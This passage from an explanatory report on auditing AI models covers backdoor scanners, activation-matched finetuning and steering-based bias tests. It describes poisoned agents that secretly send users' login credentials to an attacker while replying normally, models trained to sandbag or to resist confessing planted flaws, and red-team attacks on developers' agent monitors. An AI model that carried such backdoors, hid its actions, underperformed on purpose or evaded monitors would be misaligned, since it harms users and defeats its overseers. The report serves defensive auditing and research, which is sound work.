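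The scoring in the third step looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's answers differ from its usual ones. The fragment and the rest of the prompt have little influence on each other inside the model. The choice of next word also becomes much less random, which the scanner measures by entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …),

where each *p* is the probability of one possible next token. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, *H* is about 6.9. If one is certain, *H* is 0.

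The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code after one, for a total of 41 of 47. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It sometimes recovered only part of the trigger, but that part was often enough to set off the backdoor.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of clearing all 13. If a model-sharing site scanned 10,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, the scanner might find 9 of the 10, but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean it also flagged about 100 clean models.

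The scanner might also miss the dishonest claims handler's backdoor. It used one measure to decide whether a fragment triggered a fixed response and another to decide whether it triggered insecure code. Neither is suited to spotting an unjustified approval, so somebody would have to write a new measure for claims decisions and test the model with claims instead of general questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues also expect difficulty with triggers that depend on context, and with attackers who train the backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so the insurer couldn't use it on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

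Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, question how often the scanner can rely on memorisation. They tested a backdoor they had made and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. This suggests that the scanner's results on 47 models may depend on how the attacker trained the model, although one backdoor doesn't refute those results.

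Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of other prompts and rank the groups by how much their activations differ between the two models.

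The differences also appeared on prompts that only resembled the trigger. One suspect model misbehaved when a user expressed an obsession with a particular series of novels. Prompts that just mentioned the novels stood out, as did prompts about an obsession with another fictional world, and an auditor could work from these towards the trigger. For the claims assistant, the list might point to theft claims or to one garage, and the firm would know where to concentrate its questions.

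All eight backdoored models showed a clear difference when the trigger was present. But when the trigger was an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt resembled it, so an auditor couldn't use the ranking to find it. The method also needs a suitable clean model, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They consider it complementary to Microsoft's scanner and found that it could strengthen the weak traces of memorisation.

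### Bias that a simple test misses

Researchers usually run black-box tests for bias by changing one detail in the prompt, such as an applicant's gender, and comparing the answers. Cyberey and colleagues made the change inside the model instead, with a steering vector. Researchers typically build a steering vector by taking the model's average activations on one set of texts, such as descriptions of women, and subtracting the average on a contrasting set. Adding the vector to the model's activations pushes the model towards the first concept, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the second.

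In a simulated credit decision, researchers removed any gender signal from the model's activations and then added a new one of strength λ, from −1 for masculine to 1 for feminine. The slope of the model's answers against λ measures its sensitivity to gender. If the predicted chance of bad credit falls from 32 per cent at λ = −1 to 22 per cent at λ = 1, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of λ.

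They compared this with two black-box tests. One stated each applicant's gender. The other, which they added later, left gender out and used names that nearly always belong to men or nearly always to women. Negative figures mean the model was less likely to predict bad credit for women.

| Model | Gender stated | Gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 |
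| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 |

An auditor who only stated the gender in the prompt would have concluded that Llama 3.1 was nearly unbiased and that Fin-Llama3 leaned slightly the other way. Steering suggested otherwise, and the test using names confirmed this for both models. But the names test is also a black-box test, so the first result was poor partly because the auditor had asked the question badly.

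The steering figures show how the model responds to an artificial change in its activations. That change may not match the difference between any two real applicants, so the figures don't directly measure harm. They also vary with the texts used to build the vector. In a simulated trial, the measured racial bias of Saul-7B, a legal model, was 19.7 points with one vector and 4.6 with another. Black-box results for the same trial were even less consistent, at 2.9 points when the defendant's dialect implied race and −14.7 when the prompt stated it.

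The firm could use steering to find out which personal characteristics the claims assistant is sensitive to. It could then write realistic claims that hint at those characteristics in different ways and measure the effect on payments.

### What the replies leave out

Some faults are easy to see in the operator's records without looking inside the model. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do what the user asked and, when a certain condition held, to also send the user's login credentials to an attacker. The agents did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests that met the condition. At the most predictable setting, none of their replies mentioned sending the credentials. The original model, shown the same action in its record of the conversation, mentioned it in more than 90 per cent of its replies.

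The researchers had inserted the harmful action into ordinary conversations and left the original replies unchanged. From these, the agents learned to reply as if nothing else had happened, even though they weren't rewarded for keeping quiet. A claims assistant with the same fault would open the customer's claim and politely confirm it while sending the bank details elsewhere.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting the fault:

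| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every harmful call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Sample at high randomness without the trigger | The weights, and a way to recognise the harmful call | Harmful call on 2–4% of prompts, and never from a clean model |
| Compare the weights with those of a clean model | The original model, and the recipe for training a clean version | The poisoned models had changed 1.5 to 2.2 times as much |
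| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The recipe for training a clean version | No reliable difference |

If the harmful call appears on 2 to 4 per cent of ordinary prompts, a tester needs only about 75 to 150 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. But the tester has to see the tool calls to notice it, because the replies would look normal.

The insurer can carry out the first check itself with only grey-box access to the deployment, because it runs the tools. The perfect score is limited evidence of how well the check works, since every harmful call in the test was the same command in a different conversation. The dishonest claims handler's rule would be harder to catch, because a payment to a customer is a normal tool call.

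### Why the results disagree

Ordinary conversation reveals some flaws much more readily than others. The agent in *AuditBench* reliably recognised flattery just by chatting with the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that secretly served a particular person or group under certain conditions. Even when auditors knew the condition that activated the loyalty, five black-box techniques never detected it unless the auditors also knew whom the model served. Each result came from 30 replies per technique and model, so a detection rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed.

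How well a tool finds a flaw also depends on how the flaw was trained into the model. *AuditBench* planted some behaviours with documents that described them and others with conversations that demonstrated them. Assisted text completion found more than 80 per cent of the behaviours learned from documents, probably because it let the models continue the kind of text they had learned from. It helped much less with models trained on conversations.

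The results also depended on how the models were trained to resist confessing. One method taught them to imitate replies that gave nothing away, and a stronger one also penalised replies that confessed. White-box tools raised the agent's success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points when the stronger method was used. On the hardest models, which were trained with conversations and the stronger method, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Testing only the easiest models would therefore have made white-box tools look valuable, even though nearly every tool looked useless on the hardest.

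The results also depend on how well the tester uses a tool. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it, which helps explain why the tool did so much better when a second model wrote the prompts. Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those. The agent also failed to follow up a useful clue. A sparse autoencoder pointed to programming contests, which were closely related to a model's habit of faking solutions to coding problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

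A better investigator might have followed that clue, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 are now available. They could change the ranking of the tools, because white-box evidence is harder to interpret and a more capable agent may get more out of it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors different resources for examining coding agents, and also found that what the auditors bring out can depend on the context they receive. A firm's success with one tool therefore depends as much on its staff and their preparation as on the tool.

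### How far model organisms stand for real flaws

Most of the evidence on these tools comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given flaws. If the flaws weren't known in advance, researchers couldn't tell how many a method had missed. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that developed by accident.

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, because researchers usually plant it with a short course of fine-tuning on one subject. As *AuditBench* notes, earlier work found that such fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internals. A flaw that developed over months of varied training could be spread much more widely. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what a backdoor did and tried to work out its trigger from the model's internals. They succeeded with simple backdoors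 but failed in more realistic settings.

A planted flaw may be harder to find than one that arises by accident, because someone has tried to hide it. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about doing so. If a model's underperformance came from its own reasoning, it might write out its plan, which an auditor could read. The game therefore represents a dishonest developer better than an accident in training.

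In tests on released models, Kane and colleagues had good results with two flaws that nobody is known to have planted: Qwen's habit of pretending to run code, and the tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress after several turns of conversation. However, they knew about both flaws in advance. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two released Chinese models and got a much weaker signal than from any of their backdoored models. On a scale where 1.645 marks the top 5 per cent of prompt groups, the backdoored models' triggers scored between 7 and 205. Politically sensitive prompts scored 5.0 on Qwen2.5 and 0.85 on DeepSeek.

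The firm could test how well it finds flaws before it reports on the claims assistant. The developer could plant a different known flaw in each of several copies, leave other copies unchanged and send them all to the firm unlabelled. The insurer would know not to rely on the firm's finding that the real assistant was clean if the firm missed most of the planted flaws, and to treat its warnings with caution if it reported planted flaws in the unchanged copies.

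## Whether deeper access can be given safely, and who can require it

The firm can run that trial only if the developer agrees, as with most tests that need more than a customer account. The developer has reasons to refuse, some of them good.

### What developers fear

A leak of the weights would do the most damage, because a thief could run the model without its filters and train away its refusals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and four colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, but they point out that evaluators can reveal a lot of information even without access to the weights.

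Token probabilities reveal parts of a model's design. A language model computes scores for many thousands of possible tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, and someone who sees enough scores can work out the list's length. Activations and gradients reveal more, and could in principle help someone reconstruct some of the weights.

An evaluator who tests a model's safeguards ends up with notes on how to get past them, which would be useful to criminals. Evaluators may also need a version without safety training to measure the model's full capabilities, and a dishonest evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Many evaluators work for several companies and carry what they learned at one into their work for the next.

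Deeper access also takes up staff time. Somebody has to build a restricted interface, approve accounts and answer questions, and the few people who know how may be busy preparing the model's release.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

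These dangers are real, but developers accept similar ones for commercial reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used Mercor for training data, and its breach may have exposed methods that each would want to hide from the other two. An evaluator with rival clients poses much the same risk. In both cases, it makes more sense to limit what the vendor or evaluator can see and keep than to do without them.

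### Which safeguards are ready

The most useful technical safeguard is an interface that runs an evaluator's tests on the developer's own servers. The evaluator can request token probabilities or send examples for fine-tuning, while the weights stay on those servers. This already works for the largest models. Charnock and colleagues note that companies have let outsiders fine-tune their models, see token probabilities and control sampling settings. The interface doesn't prevent the design leaks described above, but the developer can record every query and limit how many an evaluator sends.

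Documents need different safeguards. The developer can keep them in a secure room, screen the people who enter and give each evaluator a temporary account with access to only the necessary files. Other industries routinely use such arrangements. The three researchers who investigated the OpenAI agents' break-in worked at OpenAI's offices, so on-site work is possible at a leading AI company. Evaluators can also restrict information among their own staff. METR (2026) sorts what it receives into six levels of confidentiality, and only selected staff can see material at the strictest level.

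Contracts are the cheapest safeguard. A confidentiality agreement gives evaluators a strong reason to be careful, but it can't retrieve a copied file, and a badly written one can stop them from reporting their findings. A liaison at the developer can save time by handling all the evaluators' requests. Shared standards can save more, because developers and evaluators don't have to negotiate every condition from scratch.

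Two other technologies would require less trust, but they aren't ready for deep inspection of the largest models. An evaluator's program could examine the weights inside a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a fact about a model, such as which data it learned from, without revealing anything else. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become easier to operate and handle large computations more efficiently, though they also list enclaves among the existing safeguards for moderate access. Cai and colleagues measured low overhead for enclaves, but they used a small model and were checking which model was running, a much simpler task than studying its activations.

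In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. The safeguards for such access were therefore largely untested, so it makes sense to start with a small trial. But the lack of testing is a poor reason to refuse the more limited access that companies had already given.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, because plenty of one can be useless without the others. An evaluator who receives 2,000 pages of internal test results on Monday and has to report on Friday will hardly use them. Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. The table applies these levels to the claims assistant.

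| Level | The model | Information | Time | A test the firm could then run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries before release, with and without filters and safety training; saved checkpoints; written reasoning | System prompt, tools, safeguards, subjects covered in training, and the developer's word on its own test results | At least 20 business days | Find out whether the model or a filter protects other customers' details |
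| 2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over word choice, the filters' responses | Tool settings, and the methods behind the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | Train a copy on unjustified approvals and see how quickly it learns them |
| 3 | Activations, gradients, unrestricted methods of fine-tuning, the filters themselves | What the datasets contain and how staff prepared them; full test reports; staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Compare the model's activations with a clean model's, to see which kinds of claim stand out |

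Deeper access to the model can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose the firm wants to know how close the assistant came to rejecting a claim. With level 1 access, it would need about 1,000 replies to estimate an approval rate near 50 per cent to within 3 percentage points. If the decision is a single word, the firm could get the rate from token probabilities in one query.

But one kind of access can't always replace another. Charnock and colleagues say that a backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even for someone who has read the whole training set. They suggest level 1 access for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for models with much greater abilities, and level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

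The levels were designed for testing dangerous abilities in leading models, and they don't fit an insurer perfectly. Even level 3 doesn't include a record of who edited the archive of claims conversations, which could expose the dishonest claims handler, or a random sample of customers' real requests, which would help the firm find behaviour that is common in use but rare in tests. The insurer holds both, so it can hand them over without asking the developer.

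### What evaluators have been given

In practice, access has often fallen short of even level 1. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Two people working full time for five days would work 80 hours in total, while the auditors in the institute's sandbagging game had 240 hours and still misjudged three out of five models.

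Developers have also given private evaluators little information. In one case, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Government evaluators have received more. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its US counterpart several versions of their safeguards, along with details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses.

Outsiders have since gained more access to companies' internal work. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report with METR for a review in October 2025, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the dangers from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part in the study.

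In one exercise described on METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In another, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. This is good evidence for deeper access, because customers never interact with these monitoring systems, so an outsider with a customer account couldn't have carried out either exercise.

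### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's longest published assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work, or roughly 1,100 hours. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

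This was mainly outside-the-box access. METR was judging how fast a company was working, which nobody could have learned from a model's replies or weights.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The index it used, which combines many test scores into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but called that judgement very uncertain.

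The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly in a report about the danger of AI progress going too fast, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

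The agreement limited the harm from redaction by letting METR share its main conclusions freely, reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators it has admitted. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations. A summary might have been enough if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, but because it didn't, other experts would have wanted to see it.

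METR's access affected its view of what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

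The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large speed-up as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that the review prompted Anthropic's statement.

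### What the law requires in December 2026

METR got in because Anthropic invited it. Few outsiders can insist.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code describes three standards that an appropriate practice might meet: best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three access levels but admit that the Code is open to interpretation.

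The Code's lowest standard, best practice, has a weakness because it is defined partly by what model providers already accept. If most companies give evaluators very little access, that can count as best practice. The Code is firmer about time, recommending at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Sonnet 4.5 came out less than three months after the Code, and its evaluators had at most about a quarter of the recommended time. During a longer test, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators may end up testing a version that nobody will use.

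The European Commission has much stronger powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when documents don't settle whether a provider has complied with the Act, or to investigate large-scale risks. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 it extends to source code and weights. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But neither the insurer nor its testing firm can use this power.

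US state laws mostly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require frameworks, with incident reports due within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither law gives outside testers a right to examine a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that developers should also have to publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review them.

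Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require such audits. Nobody will know how deeply the audits examine models until they begin. An auditor could check carefully that a company followed its own safety framework without ever testing a model for a backdoor.

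### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to put evaluators inside AI companies permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that companies admit evaluators with much the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives an early outline for legislation. It calls for evaluators inside companies, risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the leading companies.

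Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff. In principle, they could notice that a company had changed a model after a test or ignored a worrying result. A visiting evaluator with a fixed list of questions might miss both.

Karpf (2026) had already objected to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking why the AI industry should police itself and pointing out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow down. The November proposal answers part of this criticism because it would rely on laws instead of promises, but it doesn't answer the worry that a leading company is helping to write its own rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture",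 as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Those objections concern Amodei's motives and influence, and access for outside evaluators could be a good idea even if both critics are right. A more practical difficulty is that, as Anthropic itself says, there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess. But an evaluator can also lose its independence by relying on that company for work or access, and a legal right of entry would help with the reliance for access.

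Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much more of the evidence about AI risk should be public. Accountants need agreed rules about what counts as income to audit a company, but AI companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If evaluators reach their verdicts in private, others can't criticise their methods or learn from them.

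Cotra wrote this six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, and Anthropic's redactions are a good example of the problem. The argument is strongest for evidence about methods and results, which other researchers need in order to develop standards. It is weaker for details that would help someone steal a model or bypass its safeguards, and a regulator or a second evaluator could examine those details in private.

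### Companies that only rent a model

None of this gives the insurer a right to inspect the model it pays for, so it can't give the testing firm that access, however much it trusts the firm. It can provide the system prompt, the document store, the tool records, the archive and a sample of real claims, as well as token probabilities if the developer's interface returns them. For anything else, the developer has to deal with the firm directly.

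The insurer has the most influence before it signs the contract. It could ask the developer to give the firm level 2 access to the fine-tuned assistant, under a confidentiality agreement that lets the firm tell the insurer about any serious fault. It could also ask for notice of changes to the model and the results of any independent audit. A company the size of Travelers might get all of this. A small insurer would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms or choose another supplier.

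If the developer refuses, the firm can still test the assistant through the interface and examine the insurer's own records. The firm's report should name the faults it could not have found this way, such as a backdoor planted before the developer fine-tuned the model. The insurer could then keep the assistant's payment limit at £200 and have a person approve anything larger, so that each wrong payment would be small.
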